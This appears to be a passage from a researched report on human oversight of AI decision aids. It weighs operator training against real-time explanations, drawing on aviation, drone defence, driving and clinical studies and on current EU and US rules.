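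TCAS calculations assume that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first command, and within about half that time if the system later reverses or strengthens the command. A pilot who stopped to study the reasons for a command could easily use up that time.

The main reason to obey a TCAS order is always the same, so instructors can teach it in advance. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. A pilot who does the opposite may be flying toward the other aircraft. This is close to what Miller has in mind, since pilots learn the reason in the classroom and hear only the order in the cockpit.

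The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 happened after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The controller, in Zurich, saw a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet converging and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its instruction, but the Tupolev's crew descended too, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, told them again to descend. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

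German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important and described TCAS as an addition to them. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets international rules for flying, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with what the controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A later version of the TCAS software was better at reversing its commands when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

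The authorities responded with a clearer rule for pilots to learn and better software, and left the command unexplained. That supports Miller and Wood. But the crew might have decided differently if the display had shown that the Boeing's TCAS command was to descend. They had two conflicting orders, and this information would have shown which one was dangerous. A brief explanation can be worth reading in five seconds if it resolves a conflict that the training left open.

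TCAS is also an easier case than most AI systems. Engineers wrote its rules, its software changes rarely, and its commands concern only climbing and descending. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, so pilots can obey without checking whether the command is right. Soldiers can't treat an AI system's choice of target that way, because obeying a wrong one could kill civilians. TCAS shows that training can produce a fast response, but it provides little evidence about whether training helps people notice a system's mistakes.

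### When conditions are new

People who learn to predict a system in familiar conditions may predict it wrongly in new ones, and may be confident when they do. Miller replies that when team members plan by talking through what could go wrong, they learn how the others think, and can use that knowledge when something they did not plan for happens. In the reconnaissance example, the plan did not cover a fuel leak, but it still helped the supervisor work out what would follow.

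This is plausible for human teams, although some evidence suggests the opposite. *Team coordination dynamics* reports an experiment in which mixed teams, whose members had not worked together for long, adapted better to unexpected changes in the task ("roadblocks") than teams that had stayed intact. Long familiarity may therefore make a team attached to its routines.

If so, instructors could disrupt those routines during practice. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) suggests doing this in simulators, on the grounds that teams can apply what they learn from the disruptions in new real-world situations. Instructors could probably adapt the approach for AI systems by feeding an agent faulty data or unusual traffic and letting controllers see how it fails. The controllers would learn some of its weaknesses and that it can surprise them.

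Wood replies that people, like machines, are unpredictable in new conditions. If a commander sends a drone or a soldier into an unmapped tunnel, nobody knows exactly what either will do, because nobody knows what they will find. The commander needs to be able to predict how the drone will respond to each thing it might find, and responsible developers can make this easier by testing it in many different conditions. For the surprises that remain, Wood relies on handlers to recognise when their system is likely to become unpredictable and to respond accordingly.

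That reply depends on the assumption, which Wood states openly, that the system doesn't learn while in service, so it doesn't answer Endsley's argument about systems that change after the course. It also requires the handler to notice that conditions have become unfamiliar for the system. A handler can see that a dog has never been in a tunnel, but may see no sign that a system's sensor has started to fail.

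## The case for combining both, and the rules that require it

Operators can't gain months of practice from looking at a display for five seconds, so employers could use training to build those skills in advance. They could use displays for information that training can't include, such as a sensor failure that morning. The National Academies committee outlined such a division in 2022.

The committee expects operators in fast-moving situations to base their decisions mainly on real-time display transparency. It expects explanations mainly to improve operators' mental models, and so their situation awareness on later occasions. For example, a controller might turn an aircraft based on the paths and altitudes on the screen, then learn after the shift why the agent tends to recommend turns over altitude changes. The controller should then be able to judge the next such advisory faster. When operators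 have enough time to read and think, both kinds of information can affect the decision at hand.

Like Miller, the committee thinks long explanations usually have to wait for a less busy time. This can still be before the decision, for example when a commander has an hour to approve a plan.

The committee presents this division as its opinion and cites no experiment that compared the two arrangements. Later in the same chapter, it lists the timing of information as a research objective. For each type of operation, researchers would have to find out what operators should learn in real time, what they should learn in planning and practice, and what can wait for a review. The committee also leaves open whether information should appear continuously, in sequence or on request. The division may be partly a compromise, since Endsley and Miller were both on the committee. If it is right, removing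 explanations from a fast task should do little harm that day and more harm weeks later, when operators meet a similar case with a poorer mental model. An experiment could test this.

The division also depends on somebody reading the explanations afterward. An operator who goes straight home after a busy shift learns nothing from a log of the agent's reasons, so the employer has to pay for review time as well as for the software.

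### A lifecycle design for defence against small drones

In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) worked out a combined approach in more detail for a US Air Force system that defends against small drones. The system proposes ways to stop each drone by checking which actions the rules of engagement allow, matching available equipment to the threats, and ranking the options by a weighted score of factors such as threat level and time.

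Operators of the existing system couldn't see why an option was unavailable against a particular drone. The system could also act on its own under certain conditions, which confused operators who didn't know the conditions. Barber and colleagues wanted to fill such gaps in operators' understanding in four phases. Training happens once, and the other three phases repeat with every mission. The examples in this table are illustrations based on their design.

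| Phase | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What the system is for and how its designers meant it to work | The system can act without approval in some conditions |
| Briefing | How it will handle the coming task, and what the surroundings imply | Which actions the rules allow in each zone around the base |
| Task | What it is doing, with reasons and predictions available | Which actions it may take against this drone now |
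| Debriefing | Why it behaved as it did at particular points | Which condition triggered an automatic response |

During the task, the information follows Chen's three levels. The first level shows which actions the rules allow or prohibit against a drone. The second shows which rule determines this, and the third shows what the rules will allow once the drone moves further along its predicted path. The system could present these as text, symbols on a map or speech.

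Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less of this as they gain experience. An operator who knows the rules for each zone can watch a drone cross a boundary and infer that the permitted actions have changed, so a plain list of actions is enough. The display could then leave out the rule and add a clarification only at critical moments, which would reduce clutter and leave operators more attention for the drones. Miller similarly argues that a shared plan makes short messages sufficient, but Barber and colleagues keep the fuller information available.

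In their design, operators choose how much to see. Barber and colleagues warn that this could make misplaced trust worse, since operators who trust the system too much may switch off the information that would correct them. A sparse display is also risky after an update. If developers change the conditions under which the system acts automatically, the display should show more again until experienced operators have learned the new conditions. The National Academies committee wants research on how to convey such changes quickly, perhaps by starting from what the operator already believes about the system.

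When Barber and colleagues described the design, they did not yet know whether it worked. They proposed an experiment with six groups. One group would get the added information in all four phases, one would get it in none, and the other four would each miss it in one phase. They would measure trust, reliance and shared understanding over repeated missions.

This would show which phase can be dropped from a complete programme with the least harm. It would show much less about which phase to fund first, because no group gets the information only in training or only on the screen. It also wouldn't fully test Miller's proposal to move information to another time, since a group that misses a phase simply gets less information.

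### What eight air traffic controllers wanted

Controllers seem to want explanations mostly for purposes outside the decision itself. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers, three of them instructors, from four countries. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detected a conflict and advised turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The interviewers then asked whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 purposes.

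All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for telling a supervisor why they had acted as they did. Six wanted them for learning from the system, and six for finding out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Two added that explanations for the last two purposes mattered more after live operations. Only four definitely wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advisory. When they agreed with it, seven needed none, and the eighth wanted one only on request.

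Controllers most wanted explanations for reports and conversations with supervisors, but they tended to rank these purposes lowest in importance and safety highest, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Explanations for reports appealed partly because they would save time on paperwork. Some controllers also hoped that the system would write the report in a way that protected them, but a report written for that purpose may not accurately describe what the system did.

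Skipping the explanation after agreeing with the advice saves time, but the controller can then miss a mistake they share with the agent. In the earlier example of aircraft D, a controller who had forgotten the radio call would make the same false assumption as the agent and agree with its turn. The controller most needs the one-line reason in this case but, judging by these interviews, is least likely to open it.

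All of the controllers also said that explanations had been very important in their own training. Instructors paused the simulator to explain a complicated situation, or went over it after the session. Explanations are therefore already a large part of how controllers build mental models, and the same sessions could include an AI system's explanations.

Eight people are too few to support fine comparisons. Even in a random sample, four out of eight would be compatible with anything from about 16% to 84% of all controllers wanting an explanation, and this sample wasn't random because Fennedy and colleagues recruited the controllers online. The contrast between reports and agreement is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between six controllers and four is not. More importantly, the controllers said what they would want from an imaginary system. None had to read an explanation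 while separating aircraft, so the interviews can't show whether explanations would have improved a decision.

### What current rules require

European and US rules mostly combine requirements for the system with requirements for the people who use it. They differ in how much they specify and in whether they already apply.

| Rule | What it requires of the system | What it requires of people and employers | Status in late 2026 |
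|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions covering its abilities and limits, and a design that lets people interpret, override and stop it | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | Nothing | Measures that help staff to understand AI | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
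| EASA guidance on explainability | Understandable and relevant information at a suitable time | Other rules govern licences and training | Guidance from 2024 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | An interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status | Training on its functioning and limits in realistic conditions | 2023 version, with an update ordered |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider, usually the developer, designs the system and writes the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses and prepares the people who supervise it. For example, the Act counts some safety systems for electricity grids as high-risk, so a grid operator's supervisors would have to be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. The Act doesn't specify whether they should see the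 reasons for an output on the screen or learn to interpret it on a course.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the package as mainly adjusting deadlines while keeping the Act's risk-based approach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the package delays the high-risk obligations for many systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as grid safety, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Before 2 December 2027, the Act doesn't oblige the grid operator to give its supervisors particular training.

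The duty to promote AI literacy already applies. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must still support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The lack of a guarantee is reasonable for office staff who use a chatbot, but it matters more for a supervisor who has two minutes to act, because a colleague's better understanding does not help the person on shift. The later requirement for competent overseers would close much of this gap.

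The EU AI Act does not cover military AI. It applies to safety-related AI in civil aviation mostly indirectly, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

In aviation, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also treats explainability for operators, or "operational explainability", separately from the kind that developers and auditors need. Fennedy and colleagues quote the definition, under which the operator should get information on how the system produces its results "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". According to Venditti and colleagues, EASA also treats the time needed to obtain an explanation as a separate consideration, so the researchers set reading times for their tower display.

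This is the only one of the four rules that addresses timing directly, but the word "appropriate" leaves the timing to the designer. Endsley and Miller could both accept the definition and still build very different systems. In November 2025, EASA moved toward regulation by opening a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. Until it adopts a final text, the definition remains non-binding guidance for applicants.

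The US Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), comes closest to the committee's division for fast situations. It requires training for operators on how the weapon works and where it fails, and an interface that shows them its status during use. It doesn't require the weapon to give them a reason for each output. The directive also keeps the 2012 version's requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

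The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to have been announced publicly, and the 2023 text is probably still in effect. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the requirement for human judgment into law. The passages it quotes from the bill repeat the word "appropriate".

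### When time or money runs short

Requiring both training and explanation determines what an employer must have in place before a shift, but not what an operator with 20 seconds left should look at. Under the committee's division, that operator should look at the display. The division is less helpful to a controller with two minutes, because the committee doesn't say how much time is enough for an explanation.

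Instructors could settle this in advance so that controllers don't have to work it out during a conflict. They might teach controllers to read the short reason when they have more than a minute left, and otherwise to separate the aircraft using their own judgment. The threshold would have to come from tests with real controllers.

Military operators may also have less time to decide while still being required to exercise judgment. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine in which AI is expected to speed up operations and systems would initiate actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But a person in the loop can still have too little time to judge a target, and neither training nor explanations can help much when there isn't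 enough time to look.

Training costs grow with the number of operators and recur as new people arrive. An explanation function costs roughly the same to develop for 20 operators as for 2,000, although developers must check it after every update. An employer with a small, stable team and a system that rarely changes would therefore tend to benefit more from training, while a large employer with high staff turnover has more reason to pay for a better display. The rules contain no such comparison, and the EU AI Act places the two costs on different parties, so a provider can save money on the interface and leave its customers to compensate with longer training.

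A programme that is short of time would probably drop explanations before training. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a US memorandum of 28 September 2026 on fielding defences against drones, the kind of system that Barber and colleagues worked on. It requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and it lets officials grant interim approval while longer-term paperwork continues. The memorandum counts a delivery as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely, which includes having the necessary training. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar condition for explanations.

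Requirements also need staff to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, while the Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects under way. Four of the ten project officials surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are weaker than a formal directive. The review also didn't examine operator training or explanations specifically. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a department will do both properly just because a document recommends it.

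A regulator could set a standard for results and let employers choose the mix of training and explanation. An employer would have to show that its operators can catch a certain share of planted errors in the time they would have in real operation. The test would have to include unfamiliar errors, or employers would train operators to recognise only the known ones. It would also have to be repeated after major updates, which would make it expensive for the systems that change most often.

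## Whether operators have time to use an explanation

To use an explanation, an operator has to notice it, read it, judge whether it is sound and act on that judgment, all in the time available for the decision. Miller doubts that overloaded operators can do this, and Endsley concedes that they often can't when the explanation is complex. Comparing the time needed with the time available settles the clearest cases. Experiments that varied time or workload help with the others, although in several of them people ignored information they had time to read.

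### A time budget for 20 words

In the earlier example, an agent wrongly advised a controller to turn aircraft A because it had no record of the call telling aircraft D to stop climbing. The agent could give its advice and reasons in 20 words: "Turn A right 15 degrees. A left turn would cross C's path, and D will pass 2,000 feet above A." The table gives estimates of how long the controller would take to use this message.

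| Step | Seconds | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message and look at it | 2 | Assumption |
| Read 20 words | 5 | About 240 words a minute, a typical rate for adults reading silently |
| Judge the reasons against the traffic | 3 | Assumption |
| Act | 2 | Assumption, close to the times that drivers needed in a simulator |
| Total | 12 | |

With a ten-second window, the controller is two seconds short. The other steps leave three seconds for reading, which is enough for 12 words. The shorter reason in the earlier example, "Left turn conflicts with C. D will be above A", has ten words and would just fit. But a controller acts by radioing an instruction to a pilot, which usually takes longer than two seconds, so even ten words would probably be too many.

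The three seconds for judging is the least certain value in the table. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) measured the combined time for reading and judging very short explanations. They asked 44 people to watch 30-second videos of everyday activities, such as cooking, and to imagine they were wearing the camera. An AI assistant then recommended an action on a simulated smartwatch, such as opening a playlist, and the participants accepted or dismissed it. An explanation in ordinary sentences added about 4.6 seconds to the decision. A structured version, which listed only the wearer's presumed goal, activity, location and a relevant object, added about 1.9 seconds.

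If a controller could read and judge the 20 words in 4.6 seconds, the whole sequence would take just under nine seconds and fit within the window. That is optimistic, because the smartwatch task wasn't safety-critical and participants had no deadline or second task. Someone deciding whether to open a playlist also has little reason to check the assistant's reasoning. Participants' acceptance rate was about 7 percentage points higher with the structured explanations than with none, but this doesn't show that they made better choices.

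A 20-word message takes 12 seconds, a tenth of a two-minute window, but the controller also has other aircraft to watch. If the controller can spend a quarter of the window, or 30 seconds, on the agent's explanations, there is time for two such messages (24 seconds) but not three (36 seconds). The full data behind the advice, for which Venditti and colleagues allow up to a minute, would not fit either.

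Operators may not use an explanation even when they have time to. They can read a reason without checking it, or skip it because the answer already seems clear. A shorter explanation helps operators who run out of time, but does much less for those who don't check what they read or have already made up their minds.

### Handovers in automated cars

Drivers are among the operators with the least time to use an explanation. Cars often use spoken messages so that drivers can keep their eyes on the road, but listening takes longer than reading. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 20-word message takes eight seconds, while the driver approaching a stopped lorry in the earlier example had only five.

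*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) tested spoken reasons with 30 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself, but a small robot beside the driver asked them to take over for events such as roadworks or fog. On the first drive of about seven minutes, the robot always gave the reason as well ("what + why"). On the second, it gave only the event or the required action, and drivers could ask for more. For half of the drivers, one in three pieces of information was wrong.

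The reasons made no measurable difference to how fast drivers took over. Drivers needed about 1.5 seconds when the robot's information was always right and 2.5 seconds when some of it was wrong, probably because they checked the road first. Timing started only after the robot finished saying "please take over", so time spent listening before that wasn't counted. Taylor and colleagues had also used a pilot study to make sure drivers had enough time to react. Reasons therefore don't have to slow down a driver who has enough time, but the experiment doesn't show how they would affect a driver who has only five seconds.

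Drivers reported more effort when the robot gave no reasons, the opposite of what Miller would expect. Their comments suggest they were uncertain about the cause and had to look for it themselves. The other workload ratings did not differ significantly. However, every driver used the version with reasons before the one without, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. A drawback of giving reasons was that drivers complied about equally often with the reliable and unreliable robots. When the robot gave no reasons, they complied less often with the unreliable one.

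Taylor and colleagues also describe earlier studies that were less favourable to explanations. In one, when time was short, people who received all three of Chen's levels trusted the system more but had worse situation awareness and performed worse than people who received only the first and third. This supports Chen's suggestion that urgent messages can leave out the reasons. In another, longer spoken messages from a collision-avoidance system overloaded drivers, which cancelled out the benefit of the system's high reliability.

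A car could also explain a handover before or after it happens. If it has data on roadworks two kilometres ahead, it can explain the coming handover while it is still driving itself, and at 110 kilometres an hour the driver has about a minute to take this in. If its sensors detect an obstacle only at the last moment, the explanation has to come afterwards and can only help with later handovers. Taylor and colleagues tested neither option, since their robot gave its reasons with the message or when the driver asked.

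### Reading a reason without checking it

Most experiments on time pressure give people enough time to read a sentence. They mainly test whether people in a hurry still check the advice.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online participants to choose medicines for fictional aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. A simulated AI system recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason, which participants could check against the rules. It recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

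In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. About half saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. It turned red at zero, but people could keep working. One group saw the AI's advice and the reason for it immediately. A second group had to enter their own answer first and could then revise it. A third got no help, and a fourth got a random mix. The table gives the averages for the first three groups. The score includes half credit for a second-best medicine, and the last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

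| Help from the AI | Timer | Seconds per alien | Score | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | |
| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | |
| Before answering | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Before answering | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

The advice helped, especially under time pressure. People without it lost 15 points when the timer was on, while people with it lost about 3. But those who saw the advice first also followed poor advice much more often. Lack of reading time probably wasn't the cause, since at 41 seconds per alien they could easily have read the one-line reason. Every group that got advice also got a reason, so the experiment can't show whether the reason made people more or less likely to follow poor advice. It does show that people in a hurry don't always check a short,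 checkable reason on the screen.

In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work both with and without a timer, in alternating five-minute blocks. Among people who started with the timer, it didn't significantly increase how often they followed poor advice. One likely reason is that they kept working fast after it was gone. If air traffic controllers do the same, they might skim explanations in the quiet half hour after a busy one. That would make it harder to train them to read explanations whenever they have more than a minute.

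Time pressure doesn't fully explain why people follow poor advice, because people without a timer still followed 41% of the poor advice they saw first. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another experiment, in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant and half had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit generally lowered accuracy, but people relied heavily on the assistant with or without it.

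Eye tracking can't show whether people are checking what they look at. In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang found that people who spent a larger share of a spatial reasoning task looking at the AI's suggestion agreed with it more. Looking at the suggestion may have persuaded them, or people who meant to follow it may have looked at it longer.

### Why hurried people keep their first answer

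In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied how long people could study a problem at the start and how long they had for their final decision. People followed the AI's suggestions more often when they had longer for the final decision, so more time doesn't always make people more independent of the AI. The effect of having longer to study the problem depended on the task.

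This seems to contradict Swaroop and colleagues, but the order was different, since people in the experiment by Cao and colleagues answered before they saw the suggestion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that time pressure keeps people close to whichever judgement came first, so they depart too little from the AI's advice if they see it first and stick to their own answer if they gave that first. The paper also cites an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people who saw an AI prediction at the start moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time.

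A controller in a hurry may ignore a correct warning about the turn they have just chosen. This complicates the Air Force's proposal that a system should criticise a human's plan instead of offering its own.

The best order may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who got a random mix of help into two halves by how often they followed poor advice. Under time pressure, the half who followed it more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came before their own answer and 70% when it came after. The order made little difference to the other half's scores, but they were faster when they saw the advice first. This exploratory analysis used a small part of the sample, so the figures are rough.

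Professionals also rely more on AI when they are short of time. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI estimate at least two weeks later. In each session, half of the images were timed. The experts relied more on the AI's estimate when the timer was running. The researchers had expected time pressure to make the experts favour AI estimates that matched their own earlier errors, but it appeared to weaken this tendency. The experts had probably forgotten most of their first estimates by the second session, so they would have started from the AI's number instead.

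### Deciding before the explanation arrives

Mastrianni and colleagues tested AI support with 35 clinicians trained in emergency care for injured patients. In each of 12 simulated cases, the clinicians listened to a spoken report lasting 73 to 108 seconds. They had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other treatment. In some cases, a display summarised the findings as the report went on. In others, it also gave an estimate of the patient's risk and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

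Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support, and they took no longer. The summary alone made no significant difference. Chance may have contributed to the gain, because clinicians due to receive a recommendation already did better before it appeared. The answers they had settled on by then were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for clinicians who had seen the same kind of summary but would get no recommendation.

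In 134 of the 408 decisions where the display was due to show a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. Clinicians ran out of time in only 8 of all 816 decisions, so most weren't short of time.

Clinicians who stayed long enough to see a recommendation often kept their answer. When they had already chosen a wrong answer and the recommendation was correct, they kept the wrong answer 51 times and corrected it 15 times. Some may not have read the recommendation, and others may have considered and rejected it. Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system was trained.

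In these cases, the system also needs information about the patient before it can recommend or explain anything, a step the time budget leaves out. It often gets that information no sooner than the clinicians do. If it waits for the full report, a third of its advice comes too late. It can reach more people by advising earlier, but it is then more likely to be wrong. An air traffic agent has less of this problem because it can calculate flight paths before a conflict becomes urgent.

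### Skipping what seems unimportant

Operators also decide which tasks deserve their attention. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance and Reliance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), thirty people handled several tasks in a simulated drone control station, and an AI system provided alerts and explanations for one of the tasks. To test priority separately from workload, the researchers set the workload to low, medium or high and gave the AI-supported task either high or low priority.

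As workload rose, people did worse on the AI-supported task and relied more on the AI, especially when the task had low priority. They also checked a smaller share of the AI's alerts, even though many were false. Yet only the task's priority significantly changed how much they used the explanations. This suggests that busy people will look at an explanation if they think the task matters.

The result doesn't refute Miller, because a sample of 30 could easily miss a moderate effect of workload. The explanations also gave only basic perceptual information, which takes less attention than a chain of reasons. In *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, a dissertation that covers this research, Alami concludes more broadly that high workload and low priority both impair proper use of such systems.

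Employers can at least influence which tasks operators put first. A controller who sees checking the agent as a side task will probably skip its explanations even when there is time to read them. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, by Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), suggests that priority also affects trust in imperfect automation. But an operator can't put every task first, so giving the agent more attention leaves less for other tasks.

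People also skip explanations that take effort to get. In the driving experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers never asked the robot for more information, and only 3 asked about more than four events. Some may already have known enough because they had heard its reasons throughout the first drive. Others said having to ask could be dangerous during a takeover. Wang and colleagues tried a version that showed the explanation automatically when the assistant was unsure and otherwise hid it behind a button. Thirty of the 44 participants complained about the extra effort.

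The test with planted errors suggested earlier could also show an employer which problem its operators have. If operators are still reading the explanation when time runs out, it is too long. If they leave it unopened with time to spare, they either don't think they need it or find it too much trouble. If they finish reading in time and still approve the error, shortening the explanation won't help.

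## Whether showing a system's workings improves situation awareness

Endsley's argument for transparent AI systems depends on the claim that operators understand a situation better when they can see what the system is doing and why. Experiments so far have had mixed results. People choosing between plans in laboratory tasks have often done better with fuller displays, but professionals in realistic simulators have sometimes done no better or missed more problems. Many experiments also measured only decisions or workload, so it's hard to tell whether the displays improved situation awareness.

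### How researchers measure awareness

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to interrupt the task and ask questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment and blank the screens. They might ask an air traffic controller which aircraft are at 35,000 feet, which two are on course to meet, and where one of them will be in three minutes. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's records. Because the questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, researchers can see which of these a display improves. But the method also tests memory, so a controller who didn't memorise an altitude because it was always on the screen gets the question wrong, even if they could have looked it up in a second.

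It's quicker to ask people to rate themselves after the task. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks how much attention the task demanded, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood the situation. It combines the answers into one score:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a controller rates understanding at 5 on a seven-point scale, demand at 6 and supply at 4. The score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If a new display makes the task feel easier and the demand rating falls to 4, the score rises to 5, even though the controller's understanding rating hasn't changed.

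Researchers can also infer awareness from performance, such as how fast operators notice a fault. Employers care most about performance, but people can perform well without understanding the situation. If an agent's advice is right 75% of the time, an operator who accepts all of it will be right equally often without looking at the traffic.

These methods can give different results for the same display. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment on planning joint missions for helicopters and drones, in which more information about the agent improved scores on the freeze test but not self-ratings of awareness. They suggest that self-ratings may reflect how confident people are in their awareness rather than how aware they are.

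The results also depend on which questions the test includes. A display that shows a robot's remaining battery charge will help people answer questions about the battery. It could also make them slower to notice somebody standing behind the robot, but the test would reveal this only if it included a question about that person.

### Choosing between an agent's plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran one of the most cited experiments supporting transparency. Participants defended a base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. In three out of eight missions, the backup was better because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

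The experiment compared three displays built on Chen's levels. The simplest showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasons, and the fullest added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. In the results quoted by the National Academies committee, adding reasons increased correct use of the agent's advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding predictions and uncertainty increased correct rejection by a further 14%, but correct use by only 2%. Workload did not rise as the displays showed more.

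The study by Mercado and colleagues is good evidence for giving reasons during a task, at least when people have time to compare two plans. It is weaker evidence about situation awareness because, as *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out, the study reported no measurements of it. Participants may have understood the mission better, or they may simply have rejected plans that the display marked as uncertain.

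In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a similar task. Each student made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change these values. A decision aid recommended one vehicle, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, because the aid had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect.

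In half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and how the aid had adjusted the values for conditions along the route.

| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
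| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The fuller display made the students faster and the task easier. Three-quarters of the advice was correct, so the rates in the table imply that about 82.5% of all choices were right with the simpler display and 86.5% with the fuller one. During practice missions without the aid, the students had been right about 83% of the time but had needed about 14 seconds. The aid with the simpler display therefore seems mainly to have saved time. This comparison is rough because the students had less experience during practice, which came first.

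Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from students accepting correct advice more often. They rejected wrong advice no more often than before, even though the fuller display contained the information needed to catch the aid's mistakes. If the aid had missed some rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but present on the map. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that more transparency may lead people to over-rely on an aid.

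About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these words meant 90% and 60%. This information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or workload, but it did affect how students responded to the advice. They were more willing to agree with the aid when it was highly confident, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 91% of its correct advice when it was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident, and they rejected 64% and 74% of its wrong advice, respectively.

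Uncertainty information seemed more useful in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, possibly because it was more specific. An operator who reads that fog may affect a vehicle's speed knows what to check, while the word "somewhat" indicates only that something may be wrong.

Tatasciore and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness either. The students in their experiment had no other task, so the results also can't show whether the extra graphs would have distracted them from one.

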